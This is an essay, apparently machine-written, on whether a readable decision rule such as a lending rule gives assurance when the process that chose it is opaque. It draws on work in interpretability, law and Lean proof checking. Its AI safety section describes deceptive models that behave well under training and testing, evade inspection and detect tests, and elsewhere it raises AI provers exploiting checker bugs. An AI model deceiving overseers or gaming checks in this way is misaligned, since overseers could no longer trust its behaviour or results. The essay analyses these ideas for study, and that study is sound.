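# Does a readable model give assurance when the process that chose it is opaque?

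## What a readable model shows and what it leaves out

A readable model is a decision procedure, such as a list of rules, a small decision tree or an equation, that a competent person can read in full and follow by hand. Lenders, hospitals and courts have reason to prefer such a model because a doctor or a judge can see how it produced a result. But a person or a program chose that model from many possible ones. The selection process is everything that led to that choice, including the data, the candidates considered, the search method, the scoring rule and the decisions people made. An auditor often cannot follow that process, even when the model itself fits on an index card. People disagree about how much confidence the model alone can support.

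The main example here is an invented but realistic rule: refuse the loan if the applicant has lived at their address for under two years. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample forms from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for telling applicants about a refusal, lists "Length of residence" among the standard reasons. According to the text of the appendix on CustomsMobile, a site that reposts federal regulations, a notice may name the factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

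### The kinds of readable model

- A rule list is a series of if-then statements.
- A decision tree is a branching set of questions, with a verdict at the end of each branch.
- A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.
- An equation may take any mathematical form; in symbolic regression a program searches for the form as well as the numbers.
- A short program computes the output in a few lines of code.
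- A sparse circuit is a neural network, or a part of one, with so few connections that a person can trace them.
- A written specification states in ordinary language how a system should behave.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave a strict test of readability, which he called simulatability. A person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. But even a large model can be easy to work through for a single case. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings, yet each applicant answers only ten questions, so a clerk could process an applicant by hand without understanding the whole tree. An auditor needs to understand the whole tree, which means knowing its output for any input.

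A model's type does little to guarantee that people can read it. Lipton pointed out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise treat a single-neuron network as readable but not a rule system with too many rules. The inputs also have to mean something to the reader. A two-line equation over columns without meaningful names is easy to compute, but the reader learns almost nothing from it.

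Some readable models make the decisions themselves, while others, called surrogates, approximate a different model that makes them. Suppose a bank's refusals come from a large neural network, and an analyst finds that the two-year rule agrees with the network on 90 per cent of applicants. Over 10,000 applications, the rule would misdescribe about 1,000 of the network's decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that even near-perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond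 its correlation with age and criminal history.

A lender can also run a readable model and keep it private. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) designed explanations for this situation in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. If the lender's rule is to refuse anyone with "income under 5K", a young applicant might be told "income under 5K and age 20 or less". That is a true reason for this refusal, but it hides how many other people the rule refuses. The auditor of the two-year rule is better placed than this applicant because the auditor has the complete rule and the bank actually runs it.

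### Three questions, and what counts as an answer

An auditor who has the rule may still want to know what the model does, whether it will work where the lender intends to use it, and why the lender or its software chose this rule over others.

A person can tell what the model does by reading it, without running a test. An applicant who has lived at the address for 23 months is refused, and one who has lived there for 25 months is not. Reading also shows that the model uses only the length of residence, so income, for example, has no effect on the result.

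Reading the rule doesn't show whether it will work, because that depends on the applicants, and the text contains no information about them. Lipton gives credit scores as an example. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, a form of linear model, and cites interpretability as a reason. Yet a borrower can improve one of the inputs, the debt ratio, by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. This raises the score but not the ability to repay. People can also have good evidence that a model works without being able to read it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that good performance on data outside the training sample gives strong inductive support for trusting the outputs of a network that nobody can interpret.

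Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish describing a model's rules from explaining why the rules are what they are. They observe that much of the work of building a model never shows up in it, including the options that developers considered and rejected. In an example of Lipton's, the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The choice of inputs can therefore reverse the sign, and the finished formula doesn't show which inputs were left out.

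ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The claim must be true or false, and must concern a definite property under stated conditions for a stated time. Evidence can include tests, inspections, simulations and audits, and an argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. "The two-year rule is a good rule" is too vague to qualify. "The rule makes no direct use of the applicant's age" is specific enough, and can be checked by reading the rule. "Among next year's applicants to this lender, those with under two years at their address would default at twice the rate of the others" is also specific enough, but checking it requires repayment records, which are hard to collect once the rule is in force because the lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have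 repaid.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "assurance" more narrowly. They borrow from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and an assurance also examines how the firm produces them. Their framework therefore includes both interviews with the people involved in a system and a study of its data, models and test results. They take it as a widely accepted premise that a better process causes better outcomes, and do not try to show this. The ISO definition is safer for this question because it does not make examining the process part of what assurance means.

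### How a selection process becomes opaque

A selection process is opaque when an auditor cannot follow it. The simplest cause is secrecy, as when a vendor sells the bank the rule but will not disclose how it found it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this kind of restricted access from opacity due to the complexity of a computation, which affects all users equally. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines the second, harder kind. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes his definition, a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A court can order a vendor to disclose its process, but disclosure does not help if no reader could follow the process.

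Sometimes nobody records the selection process. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which researchers train a model, try it on a test set, and if it does badly, change the settings and start again, perhaps with a different class of models. Each round is part of the selection, but the number of rounds is lost unless someone keeps a log.

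A full log may be no easier to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. This took over 14,000 model evaluations and more than 700,000 training runs, about fifty per evaluation. An auditor could sample a log of that size or search it by computer, but could not read all of it.

In the last case, an unreadable model runs the search, as when a neural network proposes the rules. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training of neural networks transparent, because the procedure is public and beginning students program it themselves. Stein and Raidl hold that even designers with full access may not understand how a network learns, which they attribute to sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback during optimisation and sensitivity to the training data. The two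 views are largely compatible, since the first concerns the training procedure and the second concerns what happens when someone runs it. An auditor who asks why the search produced a particular rule needs to know what happened during training.

A readable model can come from a search that isn't readable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels of transparency as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also has "algorithmic transparency", but they use that phrase mainly for the steps from a model's input to its output. Lipton used it for the learning algorithm, and in that sense the nesting fails. For example, Billa and colleagues class symbolic regression among the methods whose results a person can simulate, but it finds the equation by searching a vast space of expressions.

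### Two senses of "spurious"

People call a model spurious for two reasons that are easily confused. One is that its content includes a pattern that holds in the data used for selection but fails where the model will be used. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the records because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that made the pattern true.

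The other fault is a spurious ground of selection, which is a reason for choosing a model that has no bearing on whether the model is right, such as luck in a large search, recall of a familiar formula, or a pleasing look. Either fault can occur without the other. A careful team with excellent records could have produced the asthma rule, and a rule that somebody picks for its neatness may turn out to be true. Reading a model gives some protection against a spurious pattern, since a doctor who sees the asthma rule written out may well object to it. It doesn't expose a spurious ground, because the reason for choosing the model isn't written in the model.

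### One rule, four histories

Suppose, then, that the two-year rule reached the bank in one of four ways.

In one possible history, the rule had sound support. The bank's analysts had a reason to think short residence mattered, checked this against a large, representative set of past loans, and confirmed it on fresh data that they had not used to build, choose or tune the rule.

In another case, a program scored a million candidate rules on the same past records and kept the best. Its high score could be due to luck. Suppose one borrower in ten defaults, and each candidate picks out 400 past borrowers in a way unrelated to repayment. A typical candidate will catch about 40 defaulters. If the candidates are independent, the luckiest of the million will catch around 70, so its group will seem to default at about 1.75 times the usual rate. Real candidates overlap, which reduces the effect. Philosophers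 would say that a rule chosen this way accommodates the past records but has not yet predicted anything.

Alternatively, a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, may have proposed the rule because similar rules are common in writing about credit. The bank may then have adopted it because it sounded plausible, without consulting its own records.

In the remaining history, the records were good and the rules were tested honestly, but several rules were equally accurate, as often happens. Another of these might have refused applicants with less than a year in their current job. A manager chose the residence rule because it looked more acceptable in a letter to customers.

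The rule has the same text in all four histories and gives the same output for every possible applicant, so no calculation on the rule alone can distinguish the histories. Rudin gives a real example of how little a rule's appearance reveals about its origin. A machine-learning algorithm found a three-rule model that predicts rearrest using only age and the number of past crimes, but the model could pass for a rule of thumb that someone wrote without any data.

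The histories weaken the case for the rule in different ways. The lucky search and the familiar proposal give the auditor no good grounds for thinking the rule will work at this bank, though it may. The manager's choice leaves the evidence of accuracy intact but does not justify refusing people who moved recently when an equally accurate rule would have refused a different group.

There are three main positions on what the auditor should do about this. The first is that the finished model is enough, because anyone who has its complete procedure can test it and check it against expert knowledge, wherever it came from. The second, which follows Selbst and Barocas, is that the auditor must know how the model was selected, because a rule doesn't state the reasons for it. The third is that the selection history matters as evidence about a particular claim, so other evidence, such as a trial on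 fresh data, can sometimes replace it even if the selection process stays undisclosed.

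## The view that the finished model is enough

On this view, an auditor can judge the two-year rule from its text and some repayment records, without knowing who or what proposed it. The case for this view draws on what a reader can do with a complete decision procedure, and on an older argument in the philosophy of science that an idea's source does not settle whether it is true.

### Reading the procedure itself

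Rudin compares two ways to explain a model's decisions to a court or a hospital. One is to keep an unreadable model and explain it with a surrogate, a second model that approximates the first. The surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the court could use it instead. The other is to decide with a readable model, whose calculation is itself the explanation. Rudin argues that people can then detect and debate bias much more easily.

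The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it. A judge who had the formula would see what was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information about each defendant. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant who can't see the calculation has little hope of showing that an error changed the score.

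Rudin's alternative, the three-rule list for predicting rearrest, is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin summarises the model as using only age and the number of past crimes, but the first rule also uses sex. A defence lawyer who relied on the summary would miss a possible ground for objection. This mistake is a good argument for giving people the procedure rather than a description of it.

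Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. But those readers were working on the data, and an outside auditor with only the finished model would have had less information for finding such problems.

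This argument shows that a reader can dispute a decision on its content without knowing the model's history, but Rudin doesn't claim that the selection process is irrelevant. The argument depends on the reader having the model. In Rudin's later work with Zhong and Chen, lenders keep their readable models private, so applicants don't have them.

### Ideas from an opaque source

Rudin accepts that unreadable algorithms can help people discover things, as long as they are not usually the final product. The philosopher Eamon Duede defends that role in more detail. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is right. Duede argues that a neural network's opacity is a problem when scientists treat its output as a finding. If the output only suggests where to look, scientists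 can justify what they find there by other means.

One of Duede's two cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric and algebraic properties but could not say what it was. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a set of geometric ones. Its accuracy of about 78 per cent suggested that a connection existed, and three of the geometric properties accounted for most of that accuracy. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. They then constructed counterexamples, refined the conjecture, and proved the refined version. No step of the proof depends on the network, so a fault in the network could not weaken the theorem.

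The other case concerns where aftershocks occur. On a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of locations, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and an unreadable network scored 0.85. When researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, three measures of stress that geophysicists had not thought relevant explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. According to Duede, a theory rebuilt around those quantities gets its support from physical principles and from its own predictions.

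The knot case is more convincing because a proof needs no data. The earthquake theory has to be tested against data, and the test would be weaker evidence if it had used the same earthquakes the network was trained on.

Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, turns the distinction into a rule that scientists should use black-box AI to generate ideas but not to justify them. Mizrahi's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that a dream about a snake biting its tail had suggested benzene's ring shape. The dream is neither evidence for the ring nor a reason to reject it. The genetic fallacy, as defined in logic textbooks, is treating a statement's origin as if it automatically bore on its truth.

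Mizrahi allows that an origin is sometimes relevant, and says that people should then assess it as part of the justification. The two-year rule is such a case. If a program kept the rule as the best of a million candidates, that origin is a reason to discount the rule's score on the records the program searched. A defender of the finished model can reply that the discount applies only to that score, not to evidence collected later.

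### What follows from the text alone

An auditor can check some claims about a lender's model just by reading the model. Whether it uses an applicant's age, for example, depends only on its text. How often its refusals are mistaken also depends on who will apply. Neither depends on the model's history, although that history may be evidence of how often refusals are mistaken.

Suppose a lender uses a decision tree of depth two to set the largest loan it will offer, so each applicant answers two questions.

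- If income is below $30,000, the limit is $0 for an applicant with under two years at the current address and $2,000 for anyone else.
- If income is $30,000 or more, the limit is $2,000 for an applicant who missed a payment in the past year and $5,000 for anyone else.

The tree uses only income, residence and missed payments, so two applicants who differ only in age will get the same limit.

Showing that the limit never falls as income rises takes slightly more work. Suppose an applicant's income increases while their residence and payment record stay the same. If the income stays on the same side of $30,000, no answer changes, so the limit doesn't change either. If it crosses $30,000, there are four possibilities.

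| Time at address | Missed a payment? | Limit below $30,000 | Limit at $30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | Yes | $0 | $2,000 |
| Under two years | No | $0 | $5,000 |
| Two years or more | Yes | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Two years or more | No | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The limit never falls in any row. This holds for every possible applicant, including kinds the lender has never seen. The same method would also reveal a fault. If the lender cut the limit for higher earners with a missed payment to $1,000, the third row would show that a long-settled applicant could lose $1,000 of credit by earning more.

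Despite the result about age, the tree may still refuse young people more often than others, because they tend to move more often. The size of the difference depends on who applies.

### Proofs by an unreadable prover

A program of many thousands of lines is too long to check with a table like this. Instead, someone can write a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and prove that the program meets it. "The limit never falls as income rises" is a small specification, and the table completes its proof. A computer can check much longer proofs.

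Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel needs the statement and the proof, but no information about who wrote them. If the kernel is sound, meaning it accepts only valid proofs, its acceptance gives the same assurance whether a neural network or a professor wrote the proof.

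OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows how useful this is in practice. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only the same ten results came with the prompts. An outsider therefore can't follow how the model arrived at most of the proofs. But about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

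OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had been machine-checked. OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, repeats this warning.

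The withdrawals are weak evidence that checking works. They came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the error was more likely than not to fall among those even if checking had no effect. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean's kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow, and a wrong sign usually produces such a step.

These proofs fit awkwardly with Mizrahi's rule, because a black box supplied the justification as well as the idea. The rule can allow them if a theorem's justification is the check, which anyone can repeat, rather than the model's work in writing the proof.

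Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted the invalid proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a recent version of a second, independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault. Kumar thought the overlap of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the second one.

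As long as a kernel has such bugs, the nature of the prover matters somewhat. An honest mistake will rarely exploit one by chance, but a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical, having never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

Breitner responded by building a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, lists the proof's limits. It assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it does not cover the compiler and other software that turn con-leche's text into a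 running program. The official Lean kernel also had to check the proof. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, and people rushed to check it with con-leche, a checker also written by an AI. Nobody had to know how the proof or the checker had been produced.

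### Proving the right statement

A checked proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one its writer meant. In an example from Xena, a few lines of code seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement true but weaker is harder to notice, because the statement can still be proved. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

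A person who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements, but the comparison may be long. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had found nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had succeeded. This evidence is reasonable, since a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is weaker than the proof itself.

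A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. They conclude that a successful check may give no confidence in the prose argument. A reader therefore can't cite the check as evidence for a particular step in the written proof, though the mismatch doesn't count against the theorem if the Lean statement is the intended one.

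### Next year's applicants

The lender faces a similar gap between what someone has proved about the tree and what it wants to know. Suppose the lender breaks even when 10 per cent of borrowers default. Among people with low incomes and under two years at their address, 20 per cent might default in one town and 5 per cent in another. The same tree, if it refuses these people, would save the lender money in the first town and lose it money in the second. A proof about the tree's text alone therefore cannot establish that the tree will work on next year's applicants, because that also depends on how many of them would default.

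Defenders of this view reply that testing on fresh data can answer what reading the model leaves open. The lender can stop changing the model, wait for new applicants, lend to a random sample of those the model would refuse, and record who repays. This measures how the model performs on those applicants, however it was chosen, and standard statistical methods give bounds on how far off the result could be. The test would also show if the winner of the million-rule search had won by luck. That rule picked out 400 past borrowers, about 70 of whom defaulted. Among 400 new borrowers who fit the rule, about 40 would default if the pattern was luck, and about 70 if it was real and still held.

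This is a strong reply, but the fresh cases have to resemble those people will use the model on. New records from the same hospital would have confirmed the rule about asthma and pneumonia, as long as doctors kept giving asthma patients extra treatment. The lender can learn little about next year's applicants from a test on this year's if a large local employer closes in between.

A successful test also doesn't explain why the lender chose a rule that refuses people who moved recently over an equally accurate rule about time in the job. And whether the test data were fresh depends on how the lender selected the model, because data are fresh only if nobody used them to choose the rule. An auditor can make sure of this by collecting new cases after the lender has fixed the rule, but one who relies on the lender's own test has to take the lender's word for it.

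## The view that the selection process must be known

An auditor who has to take the lender's word that it didn't use the test data to choose the rule is already relying on information about how the rule was chosen. Selbst and Barocas think people need to know much more about that process, because they often can't judge a model's rules unless its builders explain why they adopted them.

### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

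Selbst and Barocas start by separating two defects that critics of machine learning often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see what the inputs have to do with the result. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because people may have no expectations for a nonintuitive pattern to contradict.

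Selbst and Barocas describe an old credit-scoring system, reported by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, that gave applicants points for how long they had lived at their address. Applicants got 39 points for less than six months, 30 for between six months and 1 year 5 months, and 27 for between a year and a half and 3 years 5 months. They did not get 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to show how hard a complex model is to explain to an applicant. But an auditor could learn the residence part in a minute and still not know why someone who moved in last month should score higher than someone who has stayed for three years. The system also favours some of the people whom the two-year rule refuses.

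Making a model readable removes its inscrutability but can leave it nonintuitive. Some critics would allow only inputs that cause the outcome, not those that merely correlate with it. Selbst and Barocas reply that this wouldn't help, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

### Judging a rule by intuition

Even when reviewers can read a model's rules, they have to judge whether those rules are an acceptable basis for a decision, for example under a law against discrimination. Selbst and Barocas argue that reviewers make this judgement by intuition, looking at a rule, trying to think of a reason why it might hold, and approving or rejecting it depending on whether they find one.

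Inspecting a readable model works well when a rule is plainly wrong, as when a pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. A doctor knows roughly how asthma should affect a patient with pneumonia, because it makes breathing harder. But skin cancer has no obvious connection with pneumonia, so the doctor would have little basis for trusting the pattern or calling it a mistake.

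People can also find an intuitive reason too easily. In one experiment, a neural network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture. The natural explanation is that wolves live in snowier places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered this finding but disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow. They concluded that an explanation for huskies in the snow would have been just as convincing.

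They give the example of a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser showed that someone was an informed consumer who makes active choices. That may be right, but if the study had found that these employees left sooner, someone could have said that people who replace a standard browser are also quick to look for a better job.

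The problem matters because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns nobody would have thought of, and those are the patterns a reviewer is least able to judge by intuition.

### Two default rules for strange patterns

A reviewer who can't explain a pattern still has to decide whether to allow it. Selbst and Barocas find two default rules in others' work. In the pneumonia and wolf examples, researchers look for and remove obviously wrong patterns, which leaves the unexplained ones in use. Some legal scholars would discard a pattern unless someone can explain it, at least if the model disadvantages a protected group. Pauline Kim takes this view of the browser example. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich apply it to an imaginary employer whose model uses applicants' taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. They would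 have a court presume that the model is really detecting group membership unless the employer can explain the link with performance. Selbst and Barocas object that musical taste might instead reflect some unrecorded trait that affects performance.

Some unexplained patterns are real and others are spurious, so whether to keep them depends on the share that are real, which depends on the selection process. Suppose a search leaves a lender with 100 patterns that nobody can explain. Using a real one saves $10,000 a year, while using a spurious one costs $5,000 in good customers turned away. If 20 are real, keeping all 100 saves $200,000 and costs $400,000, so the lender should discard them. If 50 are real, keeping them all saves $500,000 and costs $250,000, so the lender should keep them. The lender breaks even when a third are real.

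The patterns may look equally strange in both cases, so the lender can't tell which case it is in by reading them. Knowing how the search worked would help, because luck is much more likely to explain the winners of a million-rule search than to explain patterns that analysts had confirmed on fresh data.

Discarding unexplained patterns can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data. The model predicts default reliably but puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, and some of those rejected sue. In court, the lender's engineer can't explain why social media data should predict default, only that it did in the data. If the court discards unexplained patterns, the lender loses. But the lender's records might show that the team had tried the model with and without the social media data and that including it had reduced the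 racial gap, in which case banning the data would widen the gap.

### What the builders could explain

Selbst and Barocas want the people who build a model to explain the goals and constraints they started with, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses the results. For instance, one lender may want to minimise defaults and another to maximise profit, so they will train models to predict different things. Lenders can also use the same prediction differently. One might automatically refuse anyone with a predicted risk of default above 50 per cent, while a local credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40 and 60 per cent. A predatory lender could use the prediction to find people in poorly served areas who would accept an excessive interest rate, and nothing in the model would distinguish this lender from the others.

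Selbst and Barocas claim only that an explanation of this kind will leave fewer cases undecided. They accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records, and that saving money is a more doubtful justification than reducing a racial gap.

The argument makes a convincing case that intuition has limits, but a weaker one that the auditor always needs to know how the model was chosen. An employer could test whether employees with unusual browsers really stay longer by following a new group of employees, without knowing how anyone found the pattern.

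### The argument in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers also want to know how a model came about, but for a different reason. They worry that a model could behave well during training and testing but badly in use. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compares training to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to manage the child's affairs. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave, so a sycophant who does whatever pleases the child would pass, as would a schemer who plans to change course once hired. Training similarly searches a large space of possible models and picks one that performs well, regardless of what makes it perform well.

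The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes three ways of making a model transparent, meaning that people can understand how it works.

- Transparency by inspection means studying the trained model to find out what its parts do.
- Transparency by training means rewarding the model, during training, for being easy to understand.
- Transparency by architecture means choosing a type of model that is easier to understand from the start.

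Hubinger introduced these categories in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. *Transparency Trichotomy*, which compares them, puts Rudin's case for readable models under architecture. It also points out that a type of model can't be relied on just because the average one is readable, since a search returns the best-performing one. Training for transparency has a related weakness, because a model may come to score well on a measure of transparency without becoming easier to understand.

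All three methods are ways of understanding the model itself. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger adds a category for understanding the training process, which means knowing when and why the model's features developed. For example, researchers discovered that language models change abruptly during training, when they develop components called induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, these components predict that B will follow. Inspecting the finished model could reveal what an induction head does, but not that these components developed abruptly.

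### Models that play along

Hubinger's argument for studying training depends on a distinction between questions about part of a model and questions about all of it. Someone can often find out what one component does by studying that component, but to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, they have to rule out danger everywhere in the model. Hubinger calls properties that must hold throughout a model worst-case properties.

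These are hardest to establish for what Hubinger calls a deceptive model, one that can act on some understanding of its own training and pretends to have the intended goals. Such a model could behave well until something very unusual happened, and only then reconsider. Testers might never produce that event. Inspectors might also find little, because the model could avoid detection by changing how it reasons in general, even without knowing how its weights encode that reasoning. Hubinger compares this to people learning to fool a lie detector.

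Hubinger therefore suspects that the only real chance of learning a deceptive model's worst-case properties is to understand how it was trained. If researchers could follow training closely enough, they would see the model planning how to evade them.

In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, objected that this reasoning doesn't support the word "only". It shows that understanding the training process would be enough to solve the problem, but not that every other method would fail. Kirk is right about the logic. The comparison with lie detectors suggests that inspection will be difficult, not that it is impossible. The claim should still be treated as a suspicion, which is how Hubinger presented it.

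Hubinger's own plan also relies less on understanding training than this claim suggests. Deceptive models are hard to examine, so Hubinger proposes looking for a simpler trait that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and preventing that trait from developing. The plan works only if a model can't become deceptive without the trait.

The argument has little force for a model as small as the two-year rule, because anyone can read the whole rule and see that it contains no exception for unusual events. The argument is stronger for a long program or a very large decision tree, where a person can follow any one path and still miss the one that matters. Knowing who or what wrote such a model, and what the writer was rewarded for, could help an auditor decide what to look for.

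### Human experts are opaque too

Hospitals rely on doctors who can't say exactly how they reached a diagnosis, so it may seem unreasonable to demand more of a model. People's accounts of their own decisions are also often unreliable. Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which people overruled a formula's prediction because they thought they knew more about the case, and were wrong more often than not.

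This evidence partly supports Selbst and Barocas. A reviewer who decides that a rule makes sense is also relying on a judgement nobody can fully trace. If such judgements are often wrong, that is a reason not to choose models based on them.

But the objection limits what anyone can reasonably ask for. Nobody can give a complete causal history of a doctor's diagnosis, or of a rule that a neural network proposed. Selbst and Barocas mostly ask only that people explain their deliberate choices, such as the goal, the data and the options they rejected. A bank that got the two-year rule from a language model may not know why the model proposed it, but the bank can still say why it adopted the rule and whether it checked its own loan records first.

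### Records can be self-serving

An account of the selection process may also be false. The manager who chose the residence rule because it would look acceptable in a letter could write in the file that it was the most accurate option. Selbst and Barocas recognise this danger in their social media example. The engineer could have told the court that friends' credit scores are informative because people tend to have friends with similar finances. A court that required only an intuitive link might have accepted this explanation, even though the engineer knew it was an afterthought that might have little to do with how the model worked.

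Selbst and Barocas would require developers to document their decisions, but they don't expect a court to rely on the documents alone. Lawyers can demand other records and question the developers under oath. A developer who lies then has to keep the lie consistent with other people's testimony and any surviving emails and test results.

Some claims are also easier to check than others. If a team says that adding social media data reduced the racial gap, an expert with the data and code can run both versions and compare them. If a manager says the choice had nothing to do with appearances, there may be no test to run. An auditor should give much more weight to the first kind of claim. But a lender could report the one comparison that favoured its model and leave out ten that didn't, and rerunning the reported one would not reveal the others.

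### Whether good tests make the history unnecessary

Defenders of the finished model can reply that the history adds nothing once the model has done well on fresh data.

Selbst and Barocas call careful testing essential but not sufficient. They point out that even the people who build models distrust their tests, because a model can, for many reasons, do well on data held back from training and badly in practice. This supports better testing more than it supports studying the model's history, although that history may suggest which conditions to test.

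The possibility of deception is a better reply for some systems, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests. *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists adversarial dynamics and limits on data access among the difficulties in making AIs' motives safe. The two-year rule, however, cannot detect a test.

For a small readable model, then, good tests can largely replace the history as evidence of accuracy. But accuracy may not be enough to justify using the model. Where US law recognises claims of disparate impact, a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. The business needs a legitimate reason for the practice, and there must be no equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Testing the residence rule gives no information about the rule based on time in a job. The lender's records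 might show that it had considered both, although an auditor with the loan data could look for alternatives without those records.

No test of the rule can settle a claim about the lender's motive. Suppose the manager chose the residence rule because recent arrivals in the town mostly belonged to one ethnic group. The rule could be accurate, and it would give the same results if the manager had chosen it for an innocent reason. To find out whether the lender meant to discriminate, a court would need evidence of how the manager chose the rule.

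## When the history of a hypothesis changes how far to trust it

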